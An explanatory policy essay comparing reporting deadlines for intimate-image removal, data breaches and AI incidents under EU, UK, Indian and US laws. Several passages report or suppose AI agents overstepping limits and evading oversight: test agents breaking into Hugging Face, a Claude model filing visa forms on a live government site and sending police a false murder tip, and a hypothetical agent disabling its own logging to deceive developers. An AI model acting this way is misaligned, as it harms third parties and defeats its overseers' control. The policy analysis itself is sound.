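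Musk at first treated the images as a joke, replying "perfect" when Grok put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini. According to Techdirt, he said that offenders would "suffer consequences" only after the press reported that users were making such images of children. Police have since arrested several users, and victims have sued xAI. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026.

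The worst of the episode came months before the American removal duty began. Fontana and colleagues collected public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March, after the first outcry, and analyzed about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. About 3% contained a non-consensual sexual image, and the problem persisted throughout the period. The true share could be higher. The team could not load the images in another 1,436 conversations, probably in part because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those conversations contained abusive images, the share would be 5.7%.

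Almost 23% of the targets were private individuals, who have no publicist to monitor mentions of their names. A removal deadline would have given them limited help because each would have had to find the picture first. Platforms are also only required to look for identical copies, and Grok could produce a slightly different picture on request.

Many of the images would also fall outside the Act, which uses a 2022 law's definition of an intimate image that requires nudity or sexual conduct. Of the abusive requests that Grok fulfilled, 54% put someone in a sexualized outfit and 42% removed clothing or increased nudity, with some doing both. A fake of a schoolteacher in a transparent dress might qualify, but one in a bikini would not. A broader definition would catch more of the abuse but require harder judgments. The AI model that Fontana and colleagues used to screen the conversations flagged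 2,643, and only about 1,500 remained after human annotation. A platform that relied on such a model to meet a deadline would make many mistakes.

### Would a shorter deadline help?

In February 2026, with the Grok episode still in the news, India cut its limit for removing intimate images from 24 hours to two, and its limit for complying with government and court orders from 36 hours to three. The same month, the British government announced a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

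How much the extra speed is worth depends on how quickly people stop looking at a post. Suppose that an image draws half of its remaining views every 12 hours, and that the victim discovers and reports it 12 hours after it goes up. The share of views that removal prevents is then one half to the power of (12 + hours to removal)/12:

| Time from request to removal | Share of all views prevented |
|---|---|
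| 48 hours | 3% |
| 20 hours, X's average for copyright reports | 16% |
| 2 hours | 45% |

The halving time is a guess, but research that Li and colleagues cite puts the peak of online attention within the first 30 hours. A 48-hour limit is therefore late for a post that spreads quickly. Its main benefit is to stop the image from turning up for years whenever an employer or new acquaintance searches for the victim's name. That is still worth a great deal, because people who see the image can't be made to forget it.

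A two-hour limit leaves little time to check anything, especially for a small site overnight. The limit would be easier to justify if the platform only had to hide the image at first. It could then ask the poster for evidence of consent, decide within a week or two, and restore the image if the complaint was false.

Copyright law already lets users contest a removal, but using the same process for intimate images would be dangerous. In copyright cases, X sends the complainant's full name and street address to the person who posted the material. For someone whose former partner leaked the pictures, that could be worse than leaving them up. Appeals would therefore have to go through the platform, without giving the victim's details to the person who posted the images.

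The more direct approach is to stop the tool from making the image. Minnesota banned nudify tools from 1 August 2026, and xAI sued three days before the ban took effect. According to Techdirt, the judge refused to immediately block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to complain. Techdirt also criticizes the ban for covering edits that the person shown has agreed to. Separating those edits from abuse again means establishing consent, but the company can ask for it before making the image, when there is no removal deadline to meet and nobody has seen the image.

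## The 72-hour rule for reporting data breaches

European law gives a company that finds intruders in its network 72 hours to tell the authorities, but the company may file an incomplete report and fill in the gaps later. It often doesn't know what the intruders took, and may need weeks to find out. By contrast, a website that receives a removal request under the Take It Down Act already knows which image to look for.

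### What Article 33 requires

The rule is Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires the *controller*, the organization that decides how and why to use personal data, to notify its national data protection authority of a breach, where feasible, "not later than 72 hours after having become aware" of it. A controller that takes longer must explain why. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must keep a record of every breach so that the authority can check its judgment. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

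The report should describe the breach, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and what the company is doing about them. If the company doesn't know all this in time, it can supply the rest in phases "without undue further delay". The company must warn the people whose data leaked only if the risk to them is high. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for that warning or for the later phases of the report.

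Two American rules have similar time limits but different triggers:

| | EU breach rule | US rule for listed companies | Planned US rule for critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Data protection authority | Investors and the public | Federal cybersecurity agency |
| Clock trigger | Company becomes aware of a breach | Company decides that the incident is material | Company reasonably believes that an incident occurred |
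| Time allowed | 72 hours | Four business days | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Status | In force, with changes under negotiation | In force since December 2023 | Under White House review in November 2026 |

The rule for critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, comes from a 2022 law. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the details in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for finishing them. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that the government also plans a 72-hour limit for contractors that handle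 sensitive federal data.

### When does a company become aware?

The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) address when a company becomes aware of a breach. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It allows companies a short investigation first and expects them to have systems that detect breaches promptly.

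An invented case shows how much this leaves open. A security alert goes off at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and the investigation takes a week:

| What happens | When | If the clock starts here, the report is due |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags an odd login | Monday | Thursday |
| An analyst confirms that someone copied a file | Wednesday | Saturday |
| The team finds customers' names in the file | Friday | The next Monday |
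| The company's lawyers hear about it | The next Monday | The next Thursday |

Under the EDPB's definition, the 72 hours start on Friday, when the company becomes reasonably certain that personal data are involved. But an authority might decide that they started on Wednesday, because a competent team would have opened the file then. During the same days, the people who know most about the incident are trying to shut the intruder out, preserve the logs and work out which records are affected, and only they can tell the lawyers what to put in the report.

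Commenting on the EDPB's guidelines in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Tavares called the word "aware" a bit vague and asked whether a company must prove when it became aware or can simply state the date. The date usually comes from the company's own records, so an authority has to investigate to challenge it.

Authorities have sometimes fined companies for reporting late. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over its late report of a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. Staff at the American parent company had recognized the problem by 3 January 2019, but they failed to alert the data protection officer of the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users. The subsidiary learned of the bug on 7 January and reported it the next day. It considered this on time, but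 the commission ruled that it should have known by 3 January. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a theft of more than 4,000 customers' data 22 days late.

These decisions give companies less reason to keep breaches from their legal departments. But the fines were tiny for companies of that size, and the authorities could prove lateness only because internal records showed who knew what and when.

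### Listed companies and the word "material"

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2023 rule gives companies even more control over when the deadline starts. A company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide by the data vendor sec-api.io, notes that the discovery, the decision and the filing can be days or weeks apart. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no fixed deadline for the decision. It may also delay the filing if the Attorney General finds that publishing it would threaten national security or public safety.

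Lateness is therefore hard to measure. The data vendor edgar.tools examined 71 filings and found that only 12 gave the date of the materiality decision. Nine of those 12 were on time. The other 59 filings may have been on time too, but investors can't tell from reading them.

Despite this freedom, 11 companies reported incidents in the rule's first 100 days, and they filed before they could analyze the financial effects, according to Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024). By early 2025, 26 companies had filed on the form for material incidents. Only seven named a material impact in their first filing, two more did so in an amendment, and the other 17 had named none (Debevoise, 2025). National Law Review suggests that some companies may have filed because they feared being second-guessed.

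In May 2024, SEC staff told companies to use the mandatory form only for material incidents and a voluntary one for the rest. Six companies had used the voluntary form that year before the statement, and 28 used it afterward. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed the mandatory form and 50 the voluntary one, and most of the voluntary reports never led to a finding that the incident was material, according to compliancehub.wiki. The clarification changed how companies reported incidents, though the deadline stayed the same.

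Fast reporting seems to have made filings less detailed. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the bare minimum. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent filings gave more information about the affected systems and data than the first ones did, so companies may have been learning what to write. Companies can also be vague on purpose, because a detailed filing gives plaintiffs' lawyers material and may help other attackers.

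The securities industry's main lobby, SIFMA, and four banking associations want the SEC to repeal the rule. Their *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that companies would still have to disclose important incidents under the general rules. According to a summary by freewritings.law, it also argues that the deadline leads to premature disclosures, which tell investors less and expose companies to lawsuits over incomplete statements. Criminals have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023, before it took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to report the attack.

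The evidence of thin early filings supports the banks' complaint about quality, but it doesn't show that investors would learn more without a deadline, since the general rules were already in place when the SEC decided that companies were disclosing too little, too late. The SEC is preparing a proposal to simplify company disclosures, and the proposal may cover cybersecurity, according to Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*.

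### Thousands of reports, little action

European authorities have the opposite problem from the SEC, because they receive far more reports than they can investigate. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, 22% more than the year before. Ireland's commission alone received 7,781 valid notifications in 2024. About half concerned letters, emails or other messages sent to the wrong person.

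In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British authority, reviewed what had happened to such reports in the GDPR's first year. It had received about 14,000 reports and closed more than 12,000. About 17.5% of the closed cases, or around 2,100, required action from the organization. Fewer than 0.5%, or about 60 at most, led to a fine or an improvement plan.

A report that needs no action may still have been worth making, since the company may already have fixed the problem, perhaps because it knew it would have to describe the fix. But there were signs of over-reporting from the start. In September 2018 a deputy commissioner said that about a third of the 500 weekly calls to the office's breach line came from organizations that decided, after talking to staff, that they had nothing to report. Others reported everything to look transparent, and some sent incomplete reports.

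Incentives explain fairly well why companies report doubtful cases. Suppose that a report takes €1,000 of staff time and that the fine for hiding a breach would be €450,000, the amount Twitter paid for reporting late. A company that considers only these costs should report whenever the chance of being caught and fined is above 0.22%, and the chance is easily higher than that in a doubtful case.

The deadline probably sped companies up. Redscan, a security company, obtained data on 182 breaches that the British office had handled in the year before the GDPR applied. The businesses took an average of 21 days to report a breach after discovering it, and fewer than a quarter would have met a 72-hour limit. The comparison is rough because these were a selected group of cases and most of the businesses had no general duty to report. They had also taken an average of 60 days to notice the breach,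 a delay the 72-hour rule doesn't limit because its deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of the breach.

### Do disclosure laws reduce harm?

The best-known study, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), concerns American state laws that require companies to tell customers about breaches. Because states adopted these laws in different years, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a law. After adjusting for differences between states and for national trends, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6.1% on average.

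That gain is modest and was hard to detect. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims never learn how a thief got their details, or never report the theft. Bisogni and Asghari (2020) later examined data from 2005 to 2017 and again found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft.

These results give limited support to the 72-hour rule. Telling customers about a breach can help because they can then change a password, freeze their credit or take their business elsewhere, and a company that fears losing them has a reason to spend more on security. A report that goes only to an authority has none of these effects directly. Most of the state laws had no deadline in hours, so the studies can't show whether three days is better than ten.

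### Ninety-six hours and a higher threshold

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and would have to do so only if a breach was likely to cause a high risk to people. They would file through a single European portal.

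The extra day would matter most at weekends. A company that discovers a breach at 6 p.m. on a Friday now has until 6 p.m. on Monday, which includes one working day, and a 96-hour limit would give it two. The higher threshold would spare authorities most reports about misaddressed letters. The authorities supported both changes in a joint opinion in February 2026. A single portal would also help companies that must report the same attack under several laws. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes the same problem for American utilities, where one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

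Raising the threshold is the riskier change. A company must already warn the people affected if the risk to them is high, and an authority that disagrees with a company's low estimate can order it to warn them. The authority can do this because companies also report less serious breaches to it. Under the proposal, it would mostly hear from companies that had judged the risk to be high, and they would make that judgment in the first few days, when they know least. The authority could still inspect a company's records, but it would need a reason to look. One compromise would be to keep the lower threshold but let companies report minor cases in monthly batches.

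The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It would lengthen the deadline and revise which breaches companies report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with the European Parliament come next, so for now the 72 hours still apply. On the wider package, Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states would weaken data protection, while the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that they are retreating from simplification.

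### Who reads the first report

The choice between a 72-hour and a 96-hour limit matters less than what happens after a report arrives. If an official opens it three weeks later, the longer limit delays the first response from day 24 to day 25. If someone reads it within an hour and can warn other likely targets, getting the report a day earlier could save several of them from the same attack.

CISA's stated purpose is of this second kind. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". In November 2026 the agency redesigned its form to collect the type of attack and a description of the attacker's methods in standard terms, so that analysts can connect incidents that look unrelated. This information is useful even before the company knows how many people were affected, so a short first report can still help.

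An authority can read every report it receives. Ireland's 7,781 notifications come to about 31 per working day, which would occupy about five people at an hour each. Following up takes much more work, but without it a company has little reason to send the missing details. Europe's newer cybersecurity law, NIS2, partly addresses this by setting a deadline for each stage: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 and a final report a month after that. Laws on AI incidents now use the same sequence of an early notice and a later full account. A deadline for the final report lets officials see which companies haven't sent one, but staff still have to contact those companies.

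## Deadlines in the AI incident-reporting laws

AI incident-reporting laws follow the outline of Europe's 72-hour breach rule, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The laws also differ in what they count as an incident and in what event starts the deadline. These differences often affect how soon a report arrives more than the length of the deadline does.

| Rule | Clock trigger | Time allowed | Recipient | Applies from |
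|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Company becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm | National authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU AI Office | August 2025, for signatories |
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or a safety agency for the 24-hour notice | January 2026 |
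| New York, RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 if life is in imminent danger | State emergency agency and attorney general; police or a safety agency for the 24-hour notice | January 2027 or 2028 |
| White House task force | Undefined | "Immediately" | Federal officials | October 2026 |

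### Two, ten or fifteen days in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act binds the *provider* of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run a power grid. A *serious incident* is a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

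*Article 73*, in the European Commission's official online text with the amendments of July 2026, requires a provider to report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the harm, and within fifteen days at the latest. A provider that establishes this on day 3 and reports on day 14 has broken the law, although an authority would struggle to prove it.

A provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link to its system, and within ten days at most. It has two days if the system has disrupted critical infrastructure or caused a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The limit for infrastructure is probably shorter because the harm grows faster. A grid failure hurts more people every hour, while one death may be an isolated case. But a death may also be the first sign of a fault in software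 that hundreds of hospitals use, and more patients could then be harmed within the ten days.

A provider also has reason to report early because, until it has told the authorities, it may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The first report can be incomplete, but Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete one.

Providers will also have to decide whether the harm was serious, which can take time. The Commission's draft guidance tells them to weigh the duration, extent and reversibility of environmental damage, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Article 73 required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), came out that September. The first purpose it lists for the reports is early warning, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns.

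The July amendments postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice its deadlines will not apply until then. Even after those dates, makers of medical devices, for example, will use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights, because their products already come under other reporting rules.

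### The code for general-purpose models

Large language models are not high-risk systems in themselves. A different article requires developers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for companies that choose to sign it. Companies that do not sign must still report serious incidents.

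Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

After the first report, the code also requires the company to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Europe's breach rule has neither deadline. The weakness in the code's deadlines is that the company decides when an incident is resolved.

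The rule for when the deadline starts may cause more trouble. Thousands of other businesses build products on a general-purpose model, and harm usually appears first in one of those products. The deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which could be weeks after its customer knew something had gone wrong.

### Three American states

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois modelled theirs partly on it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four things:

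- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

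The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require actual harm, so the limit will mostly cover cases in which people are already hurt and others are still in danger.

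The report is short. It gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final text adopts some of California's key definitions but differs from California's law elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, incident reports contain the same four items as in California. But developers have 72 hours to report, a limit that Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

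Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026. It combines New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 24-hour notice for imminent danger. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the reporting duty begins a year later. Both could be right if the reporting duty begins after the Act takes effect, but a developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

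### Washington asks for "immediately"

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for AI, demanded that AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Anthropic had just told the task force that a test model had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement described the demand as "not optional", but they point out that it included no penalty or means of enforcement.

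It also did not define an incident. Without a trigger or a threshold, nobody can say when a company is late, even though "immediately" sounds stricter than 72 hours. The task force has since assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

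The next day, three federal agencies published definitions that the task force could use. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which cover telling affected parties, the government and the public. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones and those with reduced safeguards, as gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. The agencies' guidance defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight, even if they affect nobody outside the company.

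A *control near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the trick is not a control incident.

### Which events count

Invented cases make the differences between these definitions easier to see. In each case, the rule is assumed to cover the AI.

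| Event | EU, Article 73 | EU code | California | Federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A triage system's error contributes to a patient's death | Report in 10 days | Report in 10 days | Probably no report | Not a control incident |
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No report | Report in 5 days | No report | Not a control incident |
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters a company's network; nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Report in 5 days if the breach is serious | Only if it deceived its developer and raised the risk of catastrophe | Control incident |

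Most surprisingly, California requires developers to report stolen weights only after someone has been killed or injured. Early warning would be very useful, because a thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it anywhere, and the developer can't get it back. Summaries of the law tend to omit the injury condition. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, for example, lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without mentioning that someone must be killed or injured.

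Oddly, the same law's whistleblower protections define the term slightly more broadly, to include theft of or access to model weights that causes only property damage.

The case for reporting near misses is that they are more common than disasters and have much the same causes. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that close calls can reveal what almost fails again and again, whereas an accident reveals one failure. He adds that the think tank GovAI recommends extending the reporting laws to near misses.

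A near-miss rule for AI agents could produce too many reports, because a large developer runs enormous numbers of agents and many of them will try something they shouldn't. European data protection authorities, which ask for reports of minor breaches, get thousands about misaddressed letters. The federal agencies leave severity scores for future work, but without them a near-miss rule with a short deadline would be hard to run.

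### Belief, discovery and determination

The three states word the start of the reporting period differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the Illinois law as counting from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California counts from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours run from "determining" that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips.

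Suppose that on day 0 an engineer notices that an agent has switched off some of its own logging. By day 4 the team has enough evidence to believe that the model was deceiving them. On day 20 an internal panel concludes that this was a critical safety incident. The Illinois report is due on day 7. The New York report is due on day 23 if "determining" means the panel's decision. The California report is due on day 19 if the team discovered the incident on day 4, or on day 35 if discovery requires the panel's conclusion.

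A report under New York's 72-hour limit can therefore arrive later than one under California's 15-day limit. New York's new office can make rules, so it could specify how much evidence amounts to a determination.

Of the three triggers, reasonable belief makes it easiest for an outsider to check a company's dates. An investigator can compare the engineers' messages with the date of the report and judge whether a competent person would have believed sooner that an incident had occurred. With a determination trigger, the company itself decides when the clock starts, much as listed companies do when they decide that an event is material. The drawback of reasonable belief, which Illinois uses, is that companies will sometimes report events that turn out not to be incidents.

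As with data breaches, none of the deadlines starts until someone notices the problem. An agent's actions can go unnoticed in the logs for months, and a developer that reads its logs carelessly gets more time to report an incident than one that reads them well. Under the federal practices, companies would monitor for unexpected activity and test whether the monitors work, but the practices are voluntary.

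### Does anyone have to answer?

Of these regimes, only the EU's sets a deadline for the authority. Article 73 gives a national authority seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures, which may include a recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. If the provider and the authority both use all the time allowed, the authority acts 22 days after the provider learned of an ordinary serious incident, 17 days after a death, and nine days after an infrastructure failure, each counted from when the provider learned of it.

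The seven days start when the authority receives the first report, even if it is incomplete. If a provider sends a few lines on day 2, the authority has until day 9 to decide what to do about a system it may never have examined. The measures come from a product-safety law and concern products that present a serious risk, so an authority that finds no such risk can meet the deadline without ordering anything. Article 73 sets no consequence for missing the deadline, and the system stays on the market if that happens.

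California's emergency office "shall review" the reports it gets from developers, but the law sets no deadline. It "may" review reports from the public. Every year from January 2027, it must publish anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office can also pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. It is not required to reply to the developer or to warn another company whose model may have the same fault.

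### Secrecy and fines

A frank report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information, so a more useful report is also more dangerous for the company to write. California and New York respond by exempting the reports from their public-records laws.

The exemption prevents journalists and competitors from seeing the reports, but it does not stop officials from using them. In California, the attorney general may share incident reports and is the only person who can sue a developer for a penalty. A company's lawyers will have this in mind when they edit the first draft of a report. Aviation safety programs often promise not to punish people who report their own mistakes, but none of the three state laws appears to make a similar promise.

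The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under that provision for failing to do so. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

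New York's legislature first proposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Victims also have no right to sue under the Act, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

In the EU, Article 73 leaves penalties to the member states. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU for hiding an incident, and up to $1 million in California.

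### From 72 hours to 15 days

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. SB 53, which he signed a year later, allows 15 days.

California's legislature also loosened the rules on when the time limit starts and what counts as an incident. Under SB 1047, the time would have started once the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and incidents would have included events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of weights. Under SB 53, the time starts when the developer discovers the incident, and an incident generally requires an injury. Illinois has restored the 72-hour limit and the reasonable-belief standard, but not SB 1047 as a whole. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois law's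 core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's.

SB 53 also changed during the legislative process. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "light-touch approach" in an early analysis, when the bill required a report to the attorney general within 15 days and set the catastrophe threshold at 100 deaths. By the committee's later analysis, the bill had kept the 15-day deadline but lowered the threshold to 50 deaths, redirected reports to the emergency office and added a 24-hour tier.

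Developers argue that short deadlines produce bad reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the industry body of the leading AI companies, advises governments to avoid timelines that "don't allow for thorough analysis". The lack of detail in listed companies' early filings supports this argument. AI incidents are also difficult to analyse, and it may take weeks of experiments to learn whether a model misled its developer or merely made a mistake.

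None of these laws demands a full explanation in three days, so the objection is weaker against them than it would be against a law that did. California's form has four items, and a developer can amend it after filing. Only one item, the reason the event qualifies as an incident, needs real analysis, and a legislature could let companies write "suspected" there.

The Forum also warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond, which is more convincing. As with data breaches, a faster report helps only if someone at the authority can act on it. Its third recommendation is less convincing. It asks governments to make sure that companies don't accidentally trigger a duty to report by sharing information with one another. This is meant to keep companies talking, but a developer that is sure enough of a danger to warn its rivals probably also has grounds for a reasonable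 belief.

The opposite argument is that authorities can limit harm only while it is still happening. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety case for national security. A new way to get dangerous answers out of a model might qualify, and people find these often, so the agency would need enough staff to handle many urgent reports. At a closed-door meeting in Singapore in October 2026, several countries also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster when AI systems carry out cyberattacks, according to *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026).

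The 15-day limit hardly matters if an AI system helps to kill 50 people, because the authorities will probably hear about it long before then. It matters most for a deceptive model, because nobody outside the company knows about the incident and the company may still be using the model. But that kind of incident also takes the longest to understand, so any single limit will be either too long for an early warning or too short for a full investigation. A notice of suspicion within 72 hours, followed by updates and a final report like those in the EU code, would meet both needs better.

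California can move to a shorter limit without passing a new law. SB 53 lets the emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which a developer can then choose to follow instead. A developer that opts in would violate state law if it broke the federal standard. If Michael's reporting system results in a written standard with a specific number of hours, California could enforce a voluntary federal rule against any large developer that opts in.

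## The 2026 AI incidents measured against the deadlines

Three incidents from 2026 have enough dated records to test the deadlines in the AI laws. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The same month, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Claude models also filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department site, one in May and 19 in August, after the practice version failed to load.

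In the two cases with a known discovery date, at least four-fifths of the delay came before the company noticed anything, when no reporting deadline was running. American law did not clearly require a report of any of the three incidents.

### What happened when

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in is the fullest record, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's side. The 18 July date for the false tip comes from a local television station, as relayed in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The date when Anthropic told the police comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the split between May and August for the visa forms.

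| | Hugging Face break-in | False murder tip | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August |
| Developer notices | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | Late September | Unknown |
| Developer tells the affected body | 20 July | 7 October | Unknown, but by 9 October |
| Developer tells a regulator | EU AI Office, before OpenAI went public; exact date unknown | Unknown | White House task force, by 9 October |
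| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 October | 9 October |

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the break-in began, and OpenAI's alert came eight days after it began. The Philadelphia police heard from Anthropic after 81 days. If Anthropic noticed the tip between 21 and 30 September, 65 to 74 of those days had already passed. Under a law requiring notice within an hour of discovery, Hugging Face would have heard about a day earlier and the police one to two weeks earlier.

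The same calculation isn't possible for the visa forms without a discovery date. But the May form was on the State Department's site for more than four months before the public heard of it.

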